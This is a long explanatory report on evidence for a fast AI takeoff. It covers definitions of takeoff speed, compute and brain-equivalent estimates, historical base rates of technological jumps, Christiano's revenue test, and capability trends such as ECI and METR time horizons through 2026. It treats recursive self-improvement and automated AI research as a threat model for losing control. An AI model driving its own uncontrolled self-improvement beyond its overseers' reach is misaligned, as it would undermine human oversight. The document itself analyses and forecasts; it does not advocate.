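# Evidence for a fast AI takeoff, and AI computing power compared with human brains to 2050

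## What a fast takeoff is, and how computing power is counted

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, though some authors draw the line elsewhere. The idea dates from the 1960s, but for most of the time since then people argued about it without measurements, because AI did too little AI research to measure. In 2026 the largest AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI systems carry out. This report also covers how much computation AI systems have compared with human brains, how much they will have by 2050, and whether anyone can infer from the comparison when AI will match people.

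### The intelligence explosion

Most talk of a fast takeoff goes back to an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there "would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

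The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably", because a machine that can design a better machine may still take a long time to do it. Suppose the first redesign takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then any number of redesigns can be finished within 24 months. If each one instead takes twice as long as the one before, the first five take 31 years. Both cases satisfy Good's premises, but only the first is an intelligence explosion in the sense used here, meaning a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each round of improvement comes faster than the last.

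The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same point as a fraction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the summary that *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the relevant chapter, gives of it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second. AI that does AI research raises optimization power, but recalcitrance rises as the easy ideas run out. Whether progress speeds up depends on which grows faster, and economists use growth models to try to estimate this.

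Companies and policy researchers now use related terms for claims of very different strength. *Research acceleration* (2026), from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines "recursive self-improvement" as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. A coding assistant that saves a researcher an hour a week would qualify. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, reserves "intelligence explosion" for years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Someone could therefore truthfully report recursive self-improvement in OpenAI's sense without having shown anything about an intelligence explosion.

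### How fast is fast

Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days, as quoted by Kokotajlo in a study for the research group AI Impacts. A four-month takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition but fast to most people who argue about it today. This difference matters because evidence against a takeoff within days is not evidence against one within months.

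Bostrom's interval is also hard to measure because AI does not reach human level at everything on one day, so the interval has no clear starting date. In the breakdown that OpenAI published in November 2026, its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, avoided this problem by defining takeoff speed in terms of world output instead of intelligence. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles (and likewise over eight years before it doubles in two). It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected a slow takeoff. He argued that a slightly worse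 version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first, and that AI would already transform the world.

The word "slow" is misleading here, because output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with a recent rate of about 3%. Kokotajlo checked estimates of past world output for breaks in the slow pattern. He found one apparent case between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and another, on sparser records, between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The industrial revolution did not break the pattern. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) gives similar figures from another data set, in which no doubling of world output since 1100 has come even three times as quickly as the doubling before it. So a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first in about five thousand years. This history supports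 only a weak prior against one, because the record consists of a few doublings with rough dates, and none of them involved a machine that could do research.

A smooth curve guarantees little, as a small example shows. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches this case. The numbers below illustrate it, assuming human output grows 3% a year.

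| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 1 | 90 | |
| 1 | 92 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| 2 | 94 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| 3 | 97 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 5 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Small mismatches are due to rounding. Total output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4, before the first one-year doubling, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion. But AI output grows from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years, simply by tripling every year.

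If AI output instead grows tenfold a year while human output stays flat at 100, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 12.5, because total output then rises from 112.5 to 225 in a year. Total output rises by only an eighth in the four years before that, so this takeoff is fast, even though its curve is exactly as smooth as the first one. With human output flat, the border between slow and fast takeoffs is close to threefold growth in AI output a year.

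### Jump, speed and date

A jump off the trend, a high speed and an early date are separate claims that need different evidence, though people often treat them as one.

A jump, or discontinuity, is one advance that moves a measure of progress far above its past trend. Researchers measure its size in years of earlier progress. If a measure has risen 10 points a year and a single new system adds 50, the jump equals five years of earlier progress. Such jumps have happened in the history of technology. A jump doesn't have to lead to a takeoff, because the measure may well go back to rising 10 points a year. A very fast takeoff can also happen without a jump, as in the tenfold example above.

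The date is when the takeoff begins. One could begin in 2027 and last twenty years, or begin in 2045 and last six weeks.

The date and speed of a takeoff constrain each other. Davidson points out that if the training required for human-level AI is held fixed, a faster takeoff implies a later arrival, because weaker systems did less to speed up research along the way. The economic definition also links date and speed. If the first one-year doubling of world output begins in 2031, a slow takeoff with the four-year doubling immediately before it would require the world economy to grow about 19% a year from 2027. The economy is still growing at about 3% a year, so anyone who expects explosive growth that soon has reason to lean towards a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense.

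Economic output is a poor measure of AI capabilities, however. Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, and either can happen without the other. Regulation could keep very capable AI out of the economy for decades. In his growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed, since building a house, for example, still requires materials. He therefore prefers to track the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. He concedes that nobody can currently measure this directly.

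### Counting computation

"Compute" is the field's word for computing resources. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report, use it for the processing power, hardware and capacity needed to develop and run AI systems. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication, and the size of a computing job is the number of FLOP it takes. The similar-looking unit FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a machine.

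Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it afterwards. A developer trains each model once, but inference compute grows with the number of copies running and how long each one works on a problem.

AI chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. The H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which means that each number in the calculation takes up 16 binary digits.

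Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents:

- The rated speed of the cluster is 10^5 × 10^15 = 10^20 FLOP/s.
- Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of their rating, the cluster delivers 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
- The run takes 10^26 / (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

After the training run, the same chips can run the finished model. If one copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the cluster can run 40,000 copies at the same 40% of its rated speed. The gap between rated and delivered speed causes much confusion in this literature, because using the rated speed for one machine and the delivered speed for another can by itself make a comparison wrong by a factor of two or three.

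### Why brains come into it

Human brains are the only known case of general intelligence. If a brain does its work with some amount of computation, that amount is enough, at least for a system organised as well as a brain. A brain-equivalent is the computing speed, in FLOP/s, assumed to be enough to do what one human brain does. The usual value is 10^15 FLOP/s, about the rated speed of one H100-equivalent. Published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, and Davidson, who calls 10^15 a standard median, adds "to the extent that's a meaningful concept".

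The brain can also be used to estimate training computation. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds. It is doubtful that a lifetime of learning is the right comparison for a training run, because evolution produced much of the brain's ability before that learning began.

Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require understanding more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. Forecasters who count FLOP/s skip that understanding and ask only about the quantity of computation. Skipping it makes their method possible, but is also the main objection to it. Davidson estimated that in 2023 one could already rent as much computation as a brain performs for about $10 an hour. No AI system could then do the whole of a skilled worker's job, so enough hardware may be necessary but was plainly not sufficient.

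### What computing power has to do with speed

Computing power is therefore an uncertain guide to dates. It is more directly relevant to the speed of a takeoff, because it can drive or limit one.

Automating AI research drives a takeoff because software can be copied. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and GovAI argues that automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. The number depends on how many chips are available and how much computing power each copy needs. If the world has already installed far more computing power than a new, better algorithm requires (a hardware overhang), the number of copies could rise sharply without any new data centres.

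The same chips constrain research, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, as Cotra (2026) stresses in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In the simplest model she uses, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so without more chips, labour has to grow as the square of the speed-up. Finding improvements twice as fast would take four times the labour, and finding them ten times as fast would take a hundred times the labour, and still more once the easy ideas have gone. AI can supply that much labour if it can do the whole job, but it cannot supply chips as quickly, at least at first.

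### What would count as evidence

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines "dramatic acceleration" in the July 2026 version of its safety policy, and the definition is useful outside the company too. As Cotra reports it, two conditions must hold. Overall capabilities must improve, or look set to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to AI research. The cause must also plausibly be the automation of that research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. The second condition matters more, because a company that doubles its spending on chips may progress faster without any feedback loop.

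In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on this question. By Cotra's account, it found that Anthropic's progress over the past year had been about twice as fast as in the year before, and that AI was probably the large majority of the reason the faster pace continued. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

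Even if taken at face value, a doubled pace is much slower than a fast takeoff. A steady doubled pace brings two years of progress each year, while three years of progress in three months would require twelve times the old pace. A second doubling of the pace that took less time than the first, without a matching surge in computing power, would be strong evidence of a fast takeoff. A short interval between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it would also be evidence. So would a large jump on a broad measure of ability close to human level, though a jump on a single narrow test would be very weak evidence.

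The best evidence against a fast takeoff would be a steady pace of progress while AI did a growing share of the research. That would mean harder problems, or a shortage of chips for experiments, were offsetting the extra labour. An acceleration that followed hardware purchases would also be evidence against one, because factories and power stations take years to build. A four-year doubling of world output would rule out a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though the world would already be changing very quickly.

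Some of the evidence cited for or against a fast takeoff is mainly about when human-level AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners revise their longer timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a good reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but gradual progress could also lead to both. The absence of a surge in economic growth is weak evidence too, since, as Davidson notes, growth may pick up only long after the dangerous capabilities exist.

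## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trend

A large jump in AI ability close to human level would be evidence for a fast takeoff. One way to judge how likely such a jump is, before looking at AI itself, is to check how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) is the fullest study of this, and lists ten events that clearly pushed some measure of progress more than a century ahead of its trend.

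### Measuring a jump

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came from friends and readers, questions on Facebook and Quora, a cash bounty, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. Without a formal selection procedure, they chose cases where a jump looked likely and data were available, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis.

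For each new record in a trend, the researchers measured the gain in years of progress at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years that had passed since the previous record. They ignored jumps of less than ten years and called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years.

Superconductors make an easy example. These are materials that carry electricity without resistance once they are cold enough, and physicists have long looked for ones that work at higher temperatures. The figures come from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*:

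- From 1911 to 1986 the record rose from about 4 kelvin to 35 kelvin, or 0.41 kelvin a year.
- In 1987 a ceramic called YBa2Cu3O7 reached 93 kelvin, a gain of 58 kelvin.
- At the old rate, that gain would have taken 58 / 0.41 = 141 years.
- Only one year had passed, so the jump was 140 years.

Many historical records are sparse or noisy, so a new data point can fall far from the best guess without being very surprising. A researcher therefore also judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend. The study calls a jump "robust" if it did.

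### The jumps

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and fifteen had at least one large jump, of more than a hundred years. AI Impacts counted 88 jumps, 39 of them large. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, since a single event can move several measures at once. Only 20 of them were robust, meaning that they passed the check for a clear trend. Fourteen of those 20 were large, and they came from ten events.

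| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
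| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Some of these events changed the world, but others led to little for a long time. Katja Grace, one of the study's main authors, writes in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that the Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds and lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. Grace also notes that nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly four thousand years.

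Several famous inventions are missing from the list. Penicillin caused no sudden drop from trend in American syphilis deaths. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have put the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the data are too poor to be sure. The study's two AI trends had no ten-year jump either. AlexNet, a neural network that was an important advance in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found a four-year jump in 2008, which seems to be partly due to faster test computers.

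Several of the large jumps happened because a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got steadily faster from 1903, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown managed it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships of its day, so the jump came from the range requirement. Grace thinks someone who had followed the progress of rockets could have predicted the missile jump of 1957 for a similar reason, because a ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean.

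### The base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large robust jump at some point, but some of the trends cover thousands of years. The average trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, which would give any one measure about a 2.4% chance of a large jump between 2026 and 2050.

Counting by progress instead of time gives a higher figure. On average, 14% of the total progress in a trend came from large robust jumps. This figure is probably the better guide to AI, because the question is how likely AI is to cover the remaining distance to human level in one jump, if it gets there at all. The yearly rate is low partly because ancient trends include long periods in which almost nothing happened.

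Both figures are probably too high for technologies in general, since the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Still, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, partly because the group found many in trends where it wasn't particularly looking for them.

The rate also depends heavily on the kind of measure. Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature of a product that isn't its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. They averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job had two jumps in total, neither large. A broad score of AI ability is more like those six than like the size of a ship. Six trends are a very small sample, but they are a reason to put the chance of a large jump in such a score below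 14%.

The rate of progress after a jump matters more for takeoff speed than the jump itself. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After 1987, for example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, we should expect AI to progress faster after a jump than it did before.

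Progress can also speed up greatly without jumping ahead of its trend. Around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, growth in the land speed record increased from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year. The new records came so close together that none was as much as ten years ahead of the trend across all records.

### How much depends on the choice of measure and trend

The atomic bomb was an enormous jump in explosive power per kilogram, but no clear advance in another measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives power per kilogram relative to TNT. That figure rose from about 0.5 for early gunpowder to about 1.85 for the best explosive of 1942, doubling roughly every 600 years. The first atomic bombs reached about 4,500, a little over eleven more doublings, which would have taken about 6,800 years at the old pace.

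Nuclear weapons made explosions cheaper over several years rather than all at once. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 around 1920. The same energy cost about $16,800 from one additional early atomic bomb, or about $111,000 on average across the first nine bombs, including development. This comparison slightly favors TNT, because its price covers only the explosive and not the rest of the weapon. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* also puts the wartime cost of manufacturing nuclear weapons close to that of conventional explosives, and estimates that they had become about ten times cheaper than firebombing by 1950.

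There may be a general reason for this. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and so find the many small ones that exist. If so, the cost of getting useful work out of AI should be less likely to jump than AI's score on a narrow test.

The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. If explosives had been improving along a straight line instead of an exponential curve, the atomic bomb would have been nearly four million years ahead. The bomb was a huge jump on any reasonable assumption, but the choice of curve matters a great deal for ships. The size of Royal Navy battleships grew roughly along a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinitely steep at a finite date. Extrapolating that curve gives no ten-year jumps in the Navy's records and reduces the Great Eastern's lead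 from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes small advances look large when the trend is slow. Beauvais Cathedral became the world's tallest freestanding structure in 1569, beating the previous holder by about two metres. Record heights had barely increased over the preceding millennia, so those two metres count as a jump of 138 years, though not a robust one.

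The study counted only jumps of more than ten years ahead of trend. AI improves so quickly that a system even three years ahead would be startling and could matter a great deal for a takeoff. The study's base rates therefore don't cover the smaller jumps that are most relevant to AI.

### Whether AI is an exception

AI may be different from ships and explosives. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) collects arguments for expecting a jump near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and replies to each. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that she found none of the arguments very compelling but was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the question disagreed. Some of the replies rely on jumps being rare. AI Impacts wrote them when it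 had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, so they are weaker now.

The best-known argument is that humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees, although evolution had little time to produce the difference. If a small biological change had such large effects, a small improvement in AI might too. AI Impacts replies that evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, and by that standard early humans may not have been far ahead of other apes. It wasn't selecting for the things humans now excel at, such as science. If it had selected for science, it would probably have produced animals with chimp-sized brains that were somewhat worse scientists than humans.

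This is a strong reply, because AI companies select for useful abilities directly and should come across the intermediate versions on the way. A second reply is that humans may owe their success mostly to language, which lets people build on each other's discoveries, and not to superior individual intelligence. This is less reassuring, because it would mean that one ability made an enormous difference once it was good enough, and some other ability could do the same for AI.

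A related argument is that if human brains differ from ape brains mainly in being bigger, making AI systems bigger might improve them disproportionately. But in that case developers would already be using huge amounts of hardware by the time AI approached human level, and no easy gain would be left for the last step. Developers have scaled up their hardware enormously since 2018, which supports this reply. The reply would fail if a new algorithm suddenly made existing hardware far more useful.

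Others suspect that intelligence is conceptually simple, so somebody could discover most of it in one step. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are rare. This is its weakest reply, because it hadn't checked whether simple inventions jump more often than complicated ones. Two of the ten large jumps, nuclear weapons and the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, came soon after surprising discoveries in physics. A better answer is that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, may already be the simple idea. If so, the remaining work is mostly scaling it up and refining it, which usually happens gradually.

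Copying AI systems can make an existing jump in progress bigger, but it can't produce one on its own. Some people expect it to because a developer that has finished one system can run a great many copies, which looks like a jump in the world's total intelligence. But other software can be copied just as easily. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, and on each of them it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. This reply is strong, and stronger in 2026 than in 2018, because somewhat worse AI systems are already widely used.

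The first AGI might also start at a high level of something that matters, just as the first aeroplane was forty feet wide though nobody had previously built one the width of a sparrow. AI Impacts replies that anything important enough would also raise some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that jumps in such measures are rare. The point about broader measures seems right, but the rest of the reply relies on the base rate of jumps, so it can't be stronger evidence than the base rate itself.

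AI Impacts is too quick to dismiss the argument that uneven skills could cause a large jump in AI progress. An AI system can't completely replace a person until its weakest skill is good enough for the job, and by then its other skills may be far better than human. AI Impacts says this should happen whenever one technology replaces another, so if large jumps are rare, it can't cause them often. But something very similar happened with transatlantic flight, where aeroplanes became faster than liners well before they could fly far enough to cross.

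A better reply is that people can often do the parts of a job that a machine can't, so the machine is useful long before it can do the whole job. Programmers already work with AI that does only some of their tasks, whereas an aircraft that could fly only halfway across the Atlantic was no use for crossing it.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual progress

Christiano's argument that somebody will build slightly worse AI first rests on the same idea as the reply about audio players. He sees AI as another, faster step in the long acceleration of the world economy. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls such trends "continuous, but fast".

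The argument depends on two conditions. The slightly worse system has to be nearly as useful as the better one, and somebody has to have wanted to build it. An aeroplane that can fly 1,500 miles is nearly as useful as one that can fly 1,600, except for crossing the Atlantic. Atomic bombs did not meet the second condition in the 1930s, because even most physicists didn't believe they were feasible until a few years before 1945. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on building them. AI clearly meets the second condition, since many companies compete to sell each improvement, but people disagree about whether it meets the first.

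Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long expected a fast takeoff, compares AI to a nuclear pile. Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) explains that the analogy is about how suddenly a pile of uranium goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive as people add material, not about how powerful the bombs were. Suppose 1,000 fissions start the process, and each fission sets off k more on average. If k is 0.99, the reaction dies out within a thousand rounds, but if k is 1.01, the thousandth round has about 21 million fissions.

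So a slightly worse pile does come first, as Christiano says it should, but it does almost nothing. If AI that improves AI works the same way, the system just below the threshold may give little warning of what the one just above it will do.

The analogy fits poorly in one respect, because a pile below the threshold is useless, while AI below any such threshold has turned out to be useful, including to AI researchers. Human researchers also keep improving AI whether or not it can improve itself, so progress would already be under way when AI reached the threshold. This counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a world that looks normal until shortly before the takeoff. It doesn't show whether a threshold exists, or how fast progress would be beyond it.

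### Christiano's test by revenue

In 2023 Christiano proposed a way to test the disagreement before any takeoff. He expected general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. Supporters of the fast view expected them to earn less but hadn't said how much less. To represent their view, he gave equal probability to each of the six tenfold ranges between $10 million a year, roughly what a team of ten might earn, and $10 trillion.

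The fast view loses a sixth of its original probability each time revenue climbs one of those steps without a takeoff. Christiano guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023, which is two steps up. At that level, the fast view would have two thirds of its original probability left, and the odds would have moved towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, the factor would be 3.

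Revenue has since passed that mark. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) both relied on unnamed sources, and the Anthropic figure is for the end of July. Both figures are annual rates rather than a full year's income, and companies usually calculate such rates by scaling up a recent month or so. Together they come to about $135 billion, before counting any other company. That is 4.1 of the six steps, which leaves the fast view with 31% of its original probability and lowers the odds of a fast takeoff by a factor of 3.2. Someone who began at even odds would now give a fast takeoff about 24%, or about 29% if the range extends to $100 trillion, which Christiano allowed as a generous extension.

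These numbers depend on the assumption of an even spread, which a critic who expected a fast takeoff rejected. He said his theory was about a kind of AI that didn't exist yet, and that it no more implied how much language models would earn before then than the conservation of energy implies a half-life for tritium. He also thought it had been obvious for years that ordinary AI could earn $1 billion, since translation alone was a $60 billion industry, in which case passing $1 billion was no evidence about the speed of takeoff.

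Christiano answered that a fast takeoff does imply something about existing systems: they won't transform the world first. He accepted that someone could put all of the probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, but asked what would let AI reach $1 trillion yet stop it short of $10 trillion. His answer is convincing but limited, and it also means that people who hold the critic's view can reasonably be unmoved by $135 billion.

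Another complaint is that revenue can only count as evidence against a fast takeoff. Christiano agreed, but thought this was unavoidable. If one person predicts that something will happen at the last moment and another predicts that it could happen at any time, each day that it doesn't happen is evidence for the first prediction.

He also described a version of the fast view that the test doesn't apply to, in which AGI arrives so soon that earlier systems have no time to earn trillions. This version matters more now than it did in 2023. Revenue would have to grow about 74-fold to get from $135 billion to $10 trillion. That would take nearly four years if it tripled every year, and a little under three if it grew fivefold, which is roughly its average pace since Christiano's estimate for 2023. Even at the faster pace, revenue wouldn't reach $10 trillion before a takeoff that began in 2028,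 so someone who expects a takeoff that early has little reason to treat today's revenue as evidence that it will be slow.

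## Whether measured AI progress has been smooth, jumpy or accelerating

Revenue shows what customers will pay for AI, but tests measure more directly what it can do. The best systems soon get nearly everything right on any single test, which then can't measure further progress. Tracking a long trend therefore requires either linking many tests together or using a unit with no upper limit. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, took the first approach with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and METR took the second with its time horizons. Both show progress speeding up around 2024.

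### One score from many tests

The ECI turns a model's results on many tests into one number. It drew on 37 tests in spring 2026, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch assumes that each model has a capability C, and that each test has a difficulty D and a steepness s, related like this:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores at once. The models don't all have to take the same tests, because a single model that gets 95% on an old test and 20% on a new one is enough to place both tests on the same scale. The size of a point is arbitrary, and Epoch set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

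Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give these scores for four models that were leading when they came out:

| Model | Date | ECI | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The rates in the last column, which seem to keep rising, depend heavily on which two models one compares. Epoch's fit to the best scores over time has a single change of pace, around April 2024. After that, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, 90% faster than the implied earlier rate of about 8. A later Epoch fit, covering September 2024 to the start of September 2026, gives 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно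 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article. The difference between 14 and 16.4 is small, and the two figures cover different periods, so it is weak evidence of further acceleration.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The measure works because tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI. METR found that the models of early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, and rarely at those that took more than about four hours.

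To find a model's horizon, METR has it attempt many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR then plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates, and the slope gives the doubling time.

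The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. Those figures imply that b is about 0.53, which gives a 90% horizon of about 13 minutes on the same curve. A model reported to be capable of 14-hour tasks may therefore be unreliable at half-hour ones.

The trend also depends on the start date. The doubling times below come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, in which METR (2026) revised its set of tasks. The last column is calculated from them.

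| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Fits with later start dates give shorter doubling times because growth sped up, but they use fewer models, so the 89-day figure is the least certain of the three. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on these results, estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year. METR's November 2026 update suggests nearly the same pace. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These two claims are consistent, since growth from GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025 to 40 hours 13 months later means doubling every 3.7 months.

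The recent horizons are much less certain than the trend. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut recent values by up to 20%. The longest task in the earlier set took people about 30 hours, and few tasks came close to that, so a handful of lucky successes could move a strong model's horizon by hours. In April Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May METR called any value above 16 hours unreliable and listed Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". The November update adds much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's account of that update, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

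Human times are another source of error, because METR treats them as exact although some come from very few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so errors of this kind hardly affect the estimated speed of progress. Even a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress at the latest pace. A possible bias that ErnestScribbler had no data to test could matter more. If more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, the long tasks are harder than their times suggest, and the trend itself could be wrong.

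### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, and many people thought it broke the trend. By Todd's reading, it represented about six months of progress in two on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. But on Epoch's scale, outside estimates put it at about 161, which Todd thinks is slightly too high. A trend of 15 points a year from GPT-5's 150 would have reached 160 by then, so Mythos Preview was almost exactly on trend on that scale.

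A comment under Todd's article suggests how both can be true. The two estimates use the same Anthropic data, and the second only converts them so that OpenAI and Google models can go on the same chart. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so a large gain by the company could still fit the field's usual rate of progress.

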